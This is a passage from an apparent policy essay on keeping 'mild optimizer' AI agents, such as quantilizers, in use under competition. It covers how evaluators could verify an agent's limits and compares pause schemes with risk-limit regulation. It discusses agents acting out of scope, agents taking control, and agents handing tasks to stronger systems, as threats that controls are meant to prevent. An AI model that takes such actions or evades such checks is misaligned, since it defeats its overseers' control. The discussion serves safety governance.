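| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have a board committee review compliance |

The controls should prevent models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so they are more relevant to out-of-scope actions than a limit on the speed of research. But an auditor can only report a violation, whereas the fine in the example above worked because someone could impose it.

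### What would keep mild optimizers in use

Mild optimizers can survive competition without help if their users give up little by choosing them. In the accident example, a user who pays for all the damage would choose the mild agent even if the strong one earned 0.09 more per job. A user who pays for a tenth of the damage would switch to the strong one once it earned over 0.01 more. Users are most likely to give up little with a quantilizer when good plans are common among ordinary ones.

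If buyers and rivals could verify an agent's limits, buyers could pay more for mild agents and rivals could trust each other's restraint. An evaluator with the kind of access an employee has could check which accounts an agent can use and read logs of its actions. Checking that an agent optimizes mildly is harder. The evaluator might confirm that a quantilizer draws from the top tenth of its base distribution. They would also have to check that this distribution contains very few plans for taking control, and that the agent hadn't passed the task to a stronger system.

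If mild agents perform much worse, someone has to enforce rules on every serious competitor. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of such a scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and stop if they prove dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a maximum level of risk that independent assessors check, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. That limit would still allow about 11 percent over a year. A risk limit would favor mild agents directly if they lowered the assessed risk, whereas a speed limit would slow mild and strong agents alike. The project concedes that its scheme would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

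Such rules could bind companies, but a saboteur would ignore them. Regulators might therefore have to allow strong optimizers for work that faces deliberate attack, and restrict what those optimizers can do.
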